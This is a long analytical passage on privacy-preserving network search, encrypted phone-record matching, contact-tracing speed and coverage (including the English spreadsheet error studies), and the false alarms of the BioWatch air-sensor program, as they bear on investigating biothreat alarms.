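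The formula overstates the total for close-knit groups because it assumes no two people share a contact. But 30 contacts may be too few. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, assumed 75 and calculated 5,625 phone numbers after two hops and more than 420,000 after three, as quoted in emptywheel's *PCLOB estimates 120 million phone numbers in corporate store* (2014).

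Real phone records also point to larger numbers. Stanford researchers collected call and text logs from more than 800 volunteers and estimated that two hops from a single phone would reach roughly 25,000 people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The formula would give that result only if everyone had almost 160 contacts. Hubs, such as a popular pizzeria, probably explain part of the difference, because they put thousands of strangers within two hops of one another. But Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* notes that the estimate was still about 25,000 after the researchers excluded national hubs.

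Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, measured the effect using a month of records from a mobile network with 1.4 million people. They picked 0.01 percent of the phones at random, about 140, and calculated that an agency starting from those could observe 18.6 percent of all communications with two hops and 86.6 percent with three. Even if an agency had a separate reason to investigate each of those 140 people, three hops would therefore let it observe most of the communications on that network.

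### Protected differential privacy

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides a population into targeted people, such as terrorists or carriers of a disease, and protected people, who are everyone else. Each person has a hidden "status bit" recording which group they belong to. Investigators can learn it only through a check that takes resources, such as surveillance or a blood test. They can make a limited number of checks, ideally not many more than the number of targets, and they use the whole network of contacts to decide whom to check next. The model aims to protect each protected person's list of contacts.

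Arrests can give that information away. In an example from *Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis*, an article from the Association of American Universities, Betty has a rare disease. She is a patient of Alice, a specialist, and a relative of Charlie, another doctor. Investigators discover insurance fraud at Charlie's practice, follow the links through Betty, and discover more fraud at Alice's. When they arrest both doctors, people in town may realize that Betty is the only connection between them and conclude that she has the disease. If there had been many innocent links between the practices, the arrests would not have pointed to her.

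The usual mathematical tool for such problems is differential privacy, which limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one person's data. In its ordinary form it protects everyone equally. That would defeat the purpose here, since a search whose results barely depend on terrorists' contacts cannot find terrorists. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to protected people. A search *A* satisfies ε-protected differential privacy if

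Pr[*A*(*G*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*G′*) ∈ *S*]

for every set of outcomes *S* and every pair of networks *G* and *G′* that have the same targets and differ only in the contacts of one protected person. *A*(*G*) is the list of confirmed targets that the search produces from network *G*, Pr stands for probability, and e is about 2.718. The designer of the search chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy.

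Replacing Betty's entire contact list with a different one would change the probability of any given outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which Kearns and colleagues call the risk multiplier. Suppose the neighbors would have a 10 percent chance of concluding that Betty is ill if the search used a made-up contact list for her. With ε = 0.05, the multiplier is about 1.05, so using her real list raises the chance to 10.5 percent at most. With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72 and the limit is 27 percent. Further analysis of the published list of targets cannot raise the chance above the limit.

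### The search step by step

1. Investigators start from a seed, a person they already know to be a target.
2. They check the seed's contacts. Whenever a check reveals another target, they add that person's contacts to the queue, and they always check next whoever has the most links to confirmed targets. They stop when they have checked every contact of every confirmed target. By then they have found the seed's whole cluster, meaning all the targets they can reach from the seed by going only through other targets.
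3. To find another cluster, they give everyone they haven't checked a "statistic of proximity", a score for closeness to the confirmed targets. In the experiments, the score was the number of a person's contacts who were also contacts of a confirmed target.
4. They add random noise to each score, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the score's sensitivity divided by ε. Sensitivity is the most that one protected person's contacts can change a target's score. It is 1 for shared contacts, because one person can be only one shared contact.
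5. They check people in order of their noisy scores until they find a target, who becomes the new seed, and go back to step 2.

The second step needs no noise, even though investigators may check hundreds of innocent people during it. Its output is a list of targets connected to one another, and that list would be the same whatever contacts Betty had. Her contacts matter when investigators jump from one cluster to another, because she may be the reason they looked at Alice. The noise gives Betty deniability, since it could have led investigators to Alice by chance.

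If the search finds *k* clusters, it satisfies the definition with a total of (*k* − 1)ε. The number of people checked does not affect the total, so the loss of privacy is small when the targets belong to a few large cells, as the survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) also points out. In another version, investigators stop after a certain number of fruitless checks. That number also has to be random, because when they stop could reveal something about innocent people's contacts. This version adds noise with four times the scale for the same ε.

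### Experiments on actors and scientists

Kearns and colleagues tested the search on two real networks. One had 235,710 film actors and about 4.6 million links between actors who had appeared together. The other had 956,043 scientists and about 3.7 million links between coauthors. Neither contained a group of wrongdoers, so they created one by simulating an infection. It started with one person and spread to each contact with a fixed probability for several rounds. Some of the infected then became immune at random, which broke the group into clusters. They compared 200 runs of the noisy search with a noiseless version. The noise had a scale of 20, so each additional cluster added 0.05 to ε.

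The paper describes the results for the actors and reports that those for the scientists were similar. When one cluster was much larger than the others, both searches soon found it and then performed almost equally well, and the risk multiplier leveled off at about 1.17. When there were several fairly large clusters, the noisy search fell further behind because it spent more of its budget looking for the next cluster. When all the clusters were small, both searches found only a few targets, and the noisy one found slightly fewer. The multiplier stayed below 2 in all three cases. By the formula, it would pass 2 at the fifteenth cluster.

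These results suggest that protecting privacy need not weaken the search much, but they are weaker evidence that the search would find real attackers. The simulation placed the clusters near one another so that the network would help find them, and a careful terrorist cell would try to avoid such connections. Noise may also be a problem in a sparser network. If each person has 30 contacts, the score cannot exceed 30, and noise that averages 20 would hide most of the differences between people. Reducing the noise scale to 2 would preserve the differences, but each new cluster would then add 0.5 to ε, and after four clusters the multiplier could be as high as 4.5.

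### What the guarantee leaves out

Kearns and colleagues point out that checking everybody satisfies their definition of privacy perfectly, with ε = 0. Such a search makes no use of anyone's contacts, so it cannot reveal them. Mass surveillance therefore gets the best possible privacy score by this definition. Only the budget for checks keeps the search targeted, and its size is not set by the mathematics but chosen by whoever runs the search.

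The final version, *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (2016), acknowledges that a check is a loss of privacy, of the kind that the legal scholar Daniel Solove calls intrusion. The method can provide more secrecy about contacts in exchange for more intrusion, or the reverse. Kearns told Pacific Standard, for *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private*, that innocent people may still come under investigation and that other kinds of information may leak. In the same article, Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that both the original collection of the data and the checks are intrusive. The guarantee protects Betty from her neighbors, who see only the arrests, but not from the agency, which has everyone's contacts from the start.

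The proof also requires checks that nobody can observe. Reading someone's email secretly would qualify, but interviewing their friends would not, because the interviews reveal whom the agency chose to investigate. US law makes this requirement hard to meet. Agents can usually interview friends without a warrant, but intercepting email ordinarily requires probable cause about the person concerned. Merely knowing a suspect does not establish probable cause, just as drinking in a tavern under suspicion did not for Ventura Ybarra. Yet in the second step, investigators check people only because those people know a confirmed target.

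Checks in the model are also never wrong. If they wrongly implicated one innocent person in a thousand, a search that checked 27,000 people would put about 27 innocent people on the list. Each would lose all protection, and investigators would then check their contacts too.

### Searching records that stay encrypted

Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford address what the agency itself can see, a danger that Kearns and colleagues set aside. They begin with the High Country Bandits, who robbed a series of banks. The FBI obtained tower dumps covering about 150,000 phone users near three of the banks and compared them. One phone had been near all three at the relevant times, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The FBI had also acquired the numbers of about 150,000 other people, and there was no established procedure to show what happened to those numbers.

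Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way to make the same comparison without reading the other numbers. Several government agencies start with records that have a layer of encryption for each agency, so none can read a record unless all the others cooperate.

The encryption at this stage is randomized, so the same phone number looks different each time and nobody can tell whether two records match. Each agency in turn replaces its randomized layer with one that always turns the same number into the same code. This works because the agencies can add and remove the two kinds of layer in any order. After the last agency finishes, they can see which codes appear in every set but can't read them. If there are only a few matches, the agencies decrypt those together. If there are far more than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key,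 and the numbers remain unreadable until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

Their method for following contacts starts from a warrant that specifies a target's phone number, a maximum number of hops, and a limit on how many contacts a number may have before the search stops going through it. If the pizzeria exceeds that limit, its number still appears in the results, but its other customers don't, unless the search reaches them by another route.

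The agencies send the encrypted target number to the phone company that serves it. The company decrypts the number and returns it encrypted so that the agencies can read it only by working together. It also returns the target's contacts, each encrypted for the company that serves that contact. The agencies forward these to the right companies and repeat the process until they reach the maximum number of hops from the target. No agency can read the resulting records alone. Each company learns which of its own customers are in those records, which gives it some idea of how widely the government is searching.

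Segal and colleagues intend the agencies to compare this encrypted set with others, such as tower dumps, and decrypt only the overlap. They accept "suspicion by association" as a starting point for an investigation, but not as proof of anything. Agencies would have to delete the data of anyone they cleared.

The researchers tested the method on an anonymized Slovakian social network of 1.6 million users, using servers to simulate three agencies and four phone companies. Collecting 937 records took about 7 seconds, 27,338 took 110 seconds, and 149,535 took a little over 10 minutes. Comparing sets with a total of 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes, down from almost two hours in 2014. Real phone companies have far larger databases, but even if the process took ten times as long, getting the warrant would probably cause more delay than the encryption.

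Preparing the records is a bigger obstacle to speed. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford explain that before a search can begin, someone must put the records in the right format, encrypt them for all the agencies and store them with an approved custodian. A government that wanted to use the method within hours of an alarm would need to keep these records ready at all times.

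The protection also depends on the participants following the procedure, at least one agency refusing to conspire with the others, and no phone company secretly helping an agency. In this version, a rogue agent could alter the data to incriminate someone. Three agencies under the same president might not be independent enough, so Segal and colleagues suggest drawing the agencies from the three branches of government.

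Feigenbaum and Ford also answer critics who think the project is a mistake. Some expect a compliant court to set the limits so high that agencies could decrypt everything. Others fear that officials will cite the research as proof that mass surveillance is harmless. A third concern is what Feigenbaum and Ford call function drag. Agencies that come to rely on stored phone records may resist a new communications system that doesn't create any, and a privacy-friendly way of searching the records would strengthen their case. Changes such as Google's decision to move location data onto users' own phones might then meet more resistance. Feigenbaum and Ford accept that these concerns are reasonable, but reply that governments will keep searching such records anyway, and now mostly do so in readable form.

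### Applying the models to an alarm

Both the search by Kearns and colleagues and the method for following contacts must start from a known person, and an air filter on the National Mall doesn't identify one. Even if investigators later identified an attacker, these methods would help only if the attacker had accomplices. Otherwise, everyone they checked after that would be innocent.

Investigators need only times and places to compare the sets of people who were near different sensors. Feigenbaum and Ford mention "John Doe" warrants, in which a judge finds reasonable suspicion attached to a particular combination of times and locations before anyone has a name. How well this works depends on how many alarms there are and how precise they are. Suppose that three sensors in a metropolitan area of five million people detect the same pathogen on different days, and that 40,000 people were near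 each sensor at the relevant hour. If being near one sensor had no bearing on being near another, about 320 people would have been near any given two of the sensors, and two or three near all of them. But if the sensors record only the day, as the Mall's did, and 400,000 people passed each one, about 2,560 would have been near all three. Real crowds overlap more, because people who work or commute in the same area are often in the same places.

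After a single alarm, investigators would need another list to compare with the crowd. If they already suspected a member of some group, they could trace that person's contacts and check which of them were on the Mall. If each person has 30 contacts, going two hops, to contacts of contacts, gives 900 people. If they all lived in the area, about 7 of them would be in a crowd of 40,000 by chance. A third hop gives 27,000 people, about 216 of whom would be there by chance. A judge might let agents look more closely at 7 people but would be unlikely to allow it for 216.

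It is unclear whether encryption would satisfy the courts. Judge Reeves objected in Mississippi that phone companies would have to search all their records to find an overlap, and with encryption they would still have to process everyone's data. *Chatrie* gives the method more support, because Justice Kagan tied the search to the moment when police gain access to data. Police who hold records they cannot read have arguably not gained access to them, but the Supreme Court has not considered that situation.

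Infectious disease fits the models better in one respect, because a patient who tests positive can serve as the seed. Kearns and colleagues intended their search method to be used for epidemics as well as terrorism. But they assume that a person's status never changes. An infection keeps spreading while investigators work through their list, so someone who tests negative on Monday may be infectious by Friday.

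## What contact tracing shows about speed and coverage

Contact tracing is the best-measured case of officials starting from a signal and trying to reach particular people in time. Health departments have done it for decades, and during the COVID-19 pandemic researchers studied it closely enough to estimate the effect of a few days' delay.

The signal is usually a positive test. In forwards tracing, tracers ask the patient who they have been close to since becoming infectious, then call those people and ask them to stay at home. In backwards tracing, they look for whoever infected the patient and then trace that person's other contacts. England's national service, NHS Test and Trace, used forwards tracing, as Littlecott, Herd and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effectiveness of testing, contact tracing and isolation interventions among the general population*.

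Tracers need to reach infected contacts before those contacts infect anyone else. How long they have depends on the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. In models of COVID-19, this interval is commonly about five days.

### How many contacts, and how soon

Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, calculated how many contacts tracers must reach to stop an epidemic. They treat an epidemic as a tree in which each infected person infects *R* others, on average, before anyone detects the infection. For simplicity, they assume that people in isolation infect nobody, so the epidemic grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

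Suppose tracers reach a share *p* of the people each patient has infected, early enough to stop all of them from passing the disease on. The remaining (1 − *p*) × *R* people still spread it. The critical share, at which that number is exactly 1, is

*p* = 1 − 1/*R*

If *R* is 1.5, tracers must reach a third of infected contacts, and if *R* is 3, two-thirds.

The formula works only if tracers arrive before a contact becomes infectious. The table below shows the timing for the first person a patient infects, based on the average figures that Klinkenberg and colleagues used. Days are counted from the patient's own infection.

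| Disease | Patient becomes infectious | Doctors detect the patient | First contact becomes infectious | Time left for tracers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | day 15 | day 19 | day 30 | 11 days |
| SARS | day 5 | day 7.5 | day 10 | 2.5 days |
| Influenza | day 0.5 | day 5 | day 1 | none |

Smallpox tracing still works after a week's delay. In the full model, the critical share of contacts that must be traced stays at 1 − 1/*R* until the delay reaches about eleven days, after which tracing quickly stops working. With influenza, the first contact has already been infectious for four days when the patient is identified. Tracing barely controls influenza even without a delay, and half a day's delay is enough to make it fail. Foot-and-mouth disease is nearly as hard to control by tracing, and British authorities failed to control it by tracing infected farms.

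Controlling SARS requires tracing fewer contacts than the formula predicts, because the time to detection varies so much. Doctors detect many SARS patients before those patients infect anyone, so the few who go undetected for a long time must cause a large share of the infections. Any of the people they infect may fall ill early and lead tracers back to the person who infected them. For COVID-19, *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions in the context of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Pozo-Martin, Beltran Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which tracing in both directions could prevent two or three times as many cases as forwards tracing alone.

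Tracers can also work faster by testing contacts immediately and tracing the contacts of anyone infected, instead of waiting for symptoms. Klinkenberg and colleagues found that this saves a day or two when tracing is close to failing and makes little difference otherwise. Vietnam traced up to five generations of contacts. Littlecott and colleagues warn that quarantining contacts of contacts can reach so many people that it amounts to a local lockdown. A few hops through phone records reach most of a network for the same reason.

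### What a few days cost

Delay raises the critical share. Suppose that *R* is 1.5 and each infected person spreads the disease evenly over five days, infecting 0.3 people a day. If tracers reach infected contacts before those five days begin, they prevent all of those contacts' transmission, so they need to reach one in three to bring *R* down to 1. If they are a day late, they prevent only four-fifths of it and must reach 42 percent. Two days late, they need to reach 56 percent, and three days late, 83 percent. Four days late, they would fail even if they reached every infected contact. In general, the critical share is (1 − 1/*R*)/*s*, where *s* is the share of a contact's transmission that tracers can still prevent.

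Kretzschmar and colleagues (2020) built a more realistic model of COVID-19, whose results appear in the systematic review *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*. They assumed that physical distancing had already brought *R* down to 1.2 and that 40 percent of transmission happened before symptoms. If testing and tracing were instant and reached everyone, *R* fell to 0.8, and it fell to about the same level with 80 percent coverage. When testing took two days, tracing kept *R* below 1 only if it took no more than one further day or reached at least 80 percent of contacts. When testing took three days or longer, even instant tracing of every contact could not make up for the delay and keep *R* below 1.

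High coverage is also hard to achieve. In a pilot program in Sheffield, two-thirds of the people tracers contacted did not fully cooperate (Juneau, Briand and colleagues, 2023, *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*). Official coverage figures usually count only the contacts a patient could remember, as *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* points out. Tracing was often late even in Singapore, which had one of the more successful systems. It identified 53 of the country's first 100 patients, but tracers had reached only 13 of those 53 by the day their symptoms began.

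Phone apps can remove most of the delay, but they detect a contact only if both people use the app. In *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing*, Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues (2021) measured the technical efficacy of Norway's first app at 80 percent. They estimated that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11 percent of the close contacts the app found. Their data came from 12.5 percent of Norwegian adults. If those app users had mixed at random with everyone else, only about 1.6 percent of contacts between adults would have been between two users.

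### The English spreadsheet error

In September 2020, English health officials were sending positive test results to contact tracers in an old Excel format that holds only 65,536 rows. Results beyond that limit were left out. Between September 25 and October 2, this affected about 15,800 cases, or 15 to 20 percent of the total. The patients still got their own results, but tracers were late in reaching an estimated 48,000 of their close contacts. Officials discovered the mistake on the night of October 2. It had created something close to an experiment on the effects of delayed contact tracing, which nobody could have run deliberately.

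Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, compared 315 English districts to see whether infections rose more after the error in those that had lost many cases than in those that had lost few. The government had not published a local breakdown, so they inferred one by counting positive tests taken between September 20 and 27 that were missing from the official figures on October 2 but appeared later. This gave them 7,242 late referrals.

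Fetzer and Graeber's main estimate was that each late referral led to about 25 more infections over the next six weeks. Across their methods, the total ranged from 127,000 to 185,000 extra infections and from 1,500 to 2,000 extra deaths. Even by the lowest estimate, the error accounted for more than a fifth of all infections in the period. They advise against taking these figures at face value, because epidemics do not grow in a straight line and infections cross district borders.

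To help rule out other explanations, they controlled for 55 characteristics of each district, such as its age structure and commuting patterns, and paired districts whose epidemics had looked alike before the error. They also found that reporting gaps predicted later growth only when they came from the affected period. The version they published in 2021 reports a somewhat smaller effect of 18.6 infections per late referral. Fetzer and Graeber's *Non-Technical Summary* of that version estimates that timely tracing reduced subsequent infections by 63 percent and deaths by 66 percent.

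*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used individual records to compare 15,285 patients affected by the error with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracing took 6 days from the test for the affected patients and 3 days for the others.

The affected patients knew they were infected, but their contacts did not know they had been exposed. The delay therefore mattered mainly for the people those contacts could go on to infect, whom Findlater and colleagues call secondary contacts. Among secondary contacts outside the household, 7.9 percent became infected in the delayed group and 5.9 percent in the other group. Household contacts, who were the large majority, showed no such increase, so there was no detectable difference overall. Hospital admission rates among secondary contacts were almost identical, at 3.4 and 3.2 percent,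 and deaths did not differ detectably either.

### Why the two studies disagree

The results are much further apart than a difference in method would normally explain. In the delayed group, patients and their infected contacts named about 11,300 people outside their households. Applying the differences in infection rates to those people gives about 90 extra infections. If each of the 90 had started a chain in which everyone infected 1.5 others on average, the total would have reached a little over 4,000 after eight generations over six weeks. Fetzer and Graeber's lowest estimate is about thirty times that total.

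Some of the gap probably comes from infections that Findlater and colleagues could not detect. They counted only contacts whom patients named, and patients named on average fewer than one person outside the household. If someone infected a dozen strangers in a bar, those infections would hardly show up in their data but would appear in the district totals.

The error may also have affected Fetzer and Graeber's comparison group. In the weeks before the error, tracers reached more than 80 percent of the contacts they would eventually find, and did so within 24 hours. Fetzer and Graeber report that this share fell to just over 60 percent and stayed low for three weeks after officials fixed the problem, apparently because the backlog had overwhelmed the tracers. A backlog slows tracing for everybody, so comparing delayed patients with others from the same week misses that part of the harm.

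There are also good reasons to think Fetzer and Graeber's figure is too high. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an expert review of their paper, praises the design but notes that each patient had only about three contacts to trace. For one late referral to cause 25 infections, those contacts would have had to be implausibly infectious, and tracers implausibly good at stopping them from infecting others. Dividing the lowest total by all 15,800 delayed cases gives 8 infections per case, which is still high.

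The timing is also suspicious, because the extra infections already appear among tests taken in the week of September 21, although no case missed its referral before September 25. They peak the week after. People infected because of a missed phone call would usually have taken five or six days to develop symptoms. Some districts may have lost more cases partly because their epidemics were already accelerating in a way that the controls for earlier trends did not capture. Testing may also explain some of the rise. Tracers told contacts without symptoms that they did not need a test, so contacts who were never called may have been more likely to take one and have their infection counted.

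Findlater and colleagues are therefore more reliable on how a three-day delay affected the people whom patients named. The study that compared areas probably exaggerates the wider damage, though only such a comparison could have detected it. Neither study rules out an important effect on deaths. Among secondary contacts, three of 21,201 people in the comparison group and none of 6,045 in the delayed group died within 28 days of a positive test, which is far too few deaths to compare the groups.

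The error is also a narrow test of tracing, because it delayed tracing that was already slow. Juneau and colleagues conclude from the models that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80 percent of the contacts. Even without the error, English tracers took three days, counted from the test rather than from first symptoms. They completed tracing for 83 percent of patients and 58 percent of the contacts those patients named, for a combined coverage of about 48 percent. If much of the transmission had already happened by day three, waiting until day six could not have done much more harm.

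### How reviewers rate the evidence

Juneau and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of COVID-19 tracing. They rated the evidence from 18 models as high-certainty and the evidence from 14 observational studies as very low-certainty, although all 14 linked tracing with better control of the disease. Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues nearly reversed those ratings in *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025). They had some concerns about the quality of all 12 tracing models they examined, but rated Findlater and colleagues' study as high quality. They judged the evidence on contact tracing to be very uncertain or inconclusive.

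Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Under the system Juneau and colleagues used, models start as high-certainty evidence and observational studies as low, and reviewers then adjust each study's rating for its faults. The two reviews also addressed different questions. Researchers can use models to show with some confidence that tracing stops an outbreak *if* it is prompt and thorough and people stay at home. Ashcroft and colleagues asked what tracing had achieved in Britain, where those conditions often did not hold. Juneau and colleagues urge caution about their own high rating because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions.

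Littlecott and colleagues excluded modelling studies. They found 25 studies of testing, tracing and isolation that tried to control for other influences, and rated none as having a low risk of bias. Most reported that the measures reduced transmission, but the reviewers could not say by how much. Their review includes Fetzer and Graeber's study of the spreadsheet error but not Findlater and colleagues', while Ashcroft and colleagues' review includes Findlater but not Fetzer and Graeber, so someone who read only one review would get a very different impression of the event.

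Pozo-Martin and colleagues found that most studies comparing tracing with other measures across many countries detected little or no benefit from tracing, while some local studies found large benefits. On the Isle of Wight, for example, *R* fell from 1.3 to 0.5 after tracing was introduced in May 2020. The safest conclusion is that fast, thorough tracing can control some outbreaks, but that large national services were often not fast or thorough enough.

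### Where the comparison with security holds

Investigators who follow up an environmental alarm face the same trade-off between delay and coverage. If each attack leads to another, because accomplices act in turn or malicious software spreads between machines, the interval between steps corresponds to the generation time of a disease. A group that needs a month to prepare each attempt gives investigators time to act, as smallpox does, while software that spreads within minutes would give them far less time than influenza does. Confirming an alarm adds delay, just as waiting for a test result does in contact tracing. The 2005 tularemia result reached Washington's health officials so late that no number of extra investigators could have made up for the delay.

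Tracing a few contacts promptly can also achieve more than tracing many late. Pozo-Martin and colleagues report modeling evidence that reaching additional contacts adds little once tracing takes more than about six days on average. It therefore makes sense to start with the contacts who are easiest to find. In May 2020, the CDC advised health departments that could not investigate most of their cases to consider scaling tracing down or suspending it.

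This is a reason for an investigator to start with the dozen people who had keys to a laboratory before asking for the phone records of a whole neighborhood. A short list is quicker to check and exposes fewer innocent people. Starting with the whole neighborhood would risk a backlog like England's, in which a large number of old leads delayed the new ones.

Investigators can also work backwards, as contact tracers do. Someone who supplies several attackers resembles a patient who infects many others, because each arrest gives investigators another chance to find the supplier. This helps only if investigators catch several of the attackers, and it doesn't work against someone who acts alone and without suppliers.

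Klinkenberg and colleagues also recommend watching the share of traced people who turn out to be infected, which tends to fall as tracers widen their search. Taiwan is an extreme case. After passengers from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* went ashore there in early 2020, officials used phone positions, card payments, security cameras and license-plate readers to identify 627,386 people who might have crossed paths with them. They texted these people about symptoms and quarantine. According to Juneau and colleagues, 67 of them were tested, all with negative results, and officials found no cases.

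### Where it fails

Listing 627,386 people to warn about exposure to a virus did little harm beyond the collection of their data, but listing that many people as suspects would have been intolerable. Exposure implies no wrongdoing, so a tracer can call a great many people without the stigma that Hadjimatheou associates with being singled out as a suspect.

Tracers also depend on cooperation. Most contacts have some reason to cooperate, since the call may protect their families, but many refuse. Fetzer and Graeber list distrust of the government, fear of scams, stigma and worries about privacy among the reasons. People would presumably say even less if they expected the police to read their answers. An attacker will lie, leave the phone at home and choose accomplices who keep quiet. Voluntary interviews would therefore probably give investigators less coverage than tracers achieved.

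Contact tracers achieve most of their aim by warning people. If a contact stays at home, the tracer has succeeded, even if the contact wasn't infected or nobody ever learns who infected whom. Warning a suspect, however, may ruin an investigation, because the suspect can flee, destroy evidence or bring the attack forward. Telling exposed people to seek treatment after an alarm does resemble contact tracing, but it helps with containment rather than with finding the attacker.

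Contact tracers don't need a warrant to phone someone who was near a patient. Under *Ybarra*, investigators can't search someone just for having been near an alarm, so they need time to find better evidence and persuade a judge. The tracing models don't include this delay.

Tracers can usually clear people quickly, too. A randomized trial of about 55,000 contacts in England indicated that daily rapid tests could replace a long quarantine for contacts who kept testing negative. But investigators have no comparable test for whether someone released a pathogen or intends to, so an innocent person may stay under suspicion for months because of where they were.

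Finally, contact tracing can work even when tracers miss many people. With an *R* of 1.5, they can miss almost two in three infected contacts and still end an epidemic, provided they reach the rest in time. But investigators searching for a lone attacker who check two-thirds of the candidate set still have a one-in-three chance of missing the attacker.

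## What happened when environmental alarms went off

BioWatch, the federal program whose monitors picked up tularemia bacteria on the National Mall in 2005, has sampled the air of American cities every day since 2003. From 2003 through 2014, it declared 149 positive results. None came from an attack or turned out to be a threat to public health, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programs for Congress.

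### How BioWatch raises an alarm

A BioWatch collector vacuums air through a filter. Once a day, someone removes the filter and drives it to a public health laboratory. Technicians there use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. They first run one test for each agent the program looks for. If one is positive, they run several more tests for other stretches of the same agent's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result."

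A result can arrive 12 to 36 hours after the collector captures the agent. Sampling takes up to 24 hours, collecting and transporting the filter up to 4, and laboratory work up to 8. Because the sampling period is so long, investigators on the Mall would have had a whole day's visitors to consider.

All 149 results came from the tests for *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia. Most came from the tularemia tests, and experts attribute those to a harmless related bacterium that lives naturally in the environment. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to check how common such relatives were. Officials at the CDC and others call the results false positives, although the laboratories had usually detected real bacterial DNA.

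The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dropped the *Brucella* test in 2008, after the CDC decided that the bacterium was a lesser threat. In 2011 and 2012, DHS set a stricter limit on how many rounds of copying could count toward a positive result and introduced new tests, some of which distinguish dangerous *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. BioWatch then had no more positives through 2014. GAO did not establish that the changes were responsible, since the yearly numbers had already varied widely for unknown reasons. The stricter limit also makes the system somewhat more likely to miss a real agent.

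Nobody knows how often BioWatch would miss an attack. DHS officials said it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but GAO found that the department had never set the performance requirements needed to support that claim. DHS can't release live anthrax in a city as a test, so it relied on laboratory chambers, killed or harmless substitutes, and computer models.

### What officials do with a positive result

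After a positive result, a local committee of public health officials, first responders and others holds a call. A national conference call usually follows one to two hours later. The committee and its federal partners decide whether the result poses a risk to public health. They review known threats and order more laboratory work. They may also try to grow the organism to find out whether it is alive and which antibiotics would kill it. If they decide people are in danger, they must work out who was exposed and how to get medicine to them.

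The FBI and health officials would need many of the same facts for different purposes. Epidemiologists ask patients where they have been to find the source and others who were exposed, while FBI agents want to know who was responsible. The *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook*, which the FBI and the CDC publish together, encourages them to share information early and conduct joint interviews. That saves time and spares a sick person answering the same questions twice. But a patient may be less candid with an agent in the room, and joint interviews make it harder to keep health records out of the criminal file.

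In August 2008, a BioWatch alarm went off at the Democratic National Convention in Denver. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials learned of the tularemia detection hours before Barack Obama was due to accept the presidential nomination in front of about 80,000 people. They considered evacuating the site, distributing antibiotics or moving the speech. After about six hours, they concluded that it was a false alarm. If they had drawn up a list of possible attackers before reaching that conclusion, it would have included much of the Democratic Party's leadership.

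### The failed replacements

DHS spent years trying to build a faster system. Its "Generation-3" device was meant to test the air on site every four to six hours and send the results automatically. This would also have helped investigators, because shortening the sampling period from 24 hours to 6 cuts the candidate set by three-quarters if people pass the sensor at a steady rate.

DHS tested two versions of Generation-3 in 2010 and 2011, and one failed to meet a requirement and did not finish the tests. An earlier automatic system had crashed repeatedly during a trial in New York in 2008. DHS canceled Generation-3 in April 2014. In 2018 it ended another upgrade project, which it considered neither technically feasible nor affordable, according to later updates to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015).

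The next proposal, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), would have combined continuous air sensors with software that looked for anomalies. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could produce signals in the same range as a biological weapon. DHS hoped the software would recognize these false alarms, but nobody had developed such software for use in a city. DHS later paused the program until it had reassessed its needs, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

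Faster detection does not necessarily save more lives. GAO cites a model of an anthrax attack in which more people died when officials detected the attack in two days and took ten days to distribute medicine than when they detected it in five days and distributed medicine in two. If a disease takes more than a week to cause symptoms, a system that detects it in 4 hours and one that takes 36 hours lead to similar outcomes. A day's delay harms an investigation more than it harms treatment, because witnesses forget, cameras record over old footage and the attacker gets farther away.

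BioWatch was still collecting filters by hand in 2026. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* describes more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas, covering about a third of the US population. The program now belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* offered up to $10 million for May through July, and the agency planned to award $35 million in grants from August, mainly to pay for daily collection.

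In November 2026, DHS chose eight finalists in a contest, with nearly $1 million in prizes, for algorithms to detect unknown pathogens in the mixed genetic material of environmental samples (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). PCR tests detect only the agents they were designed to find, so they could miss an engineered one. But an algorithm that flags anything unfamiliar may also flag many harmless, uncataloged microbes.

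A New York Times article that month criticized the government for never significantly updating BioWatch. In *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, Al Mauroni (2026) argues that judging the country's defenses by its air detectors is misleading. He suggests the program survived because nobody wanted the blame for closing a flawed system that might one day have caught a real attack.

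### Why almost every alarm is false

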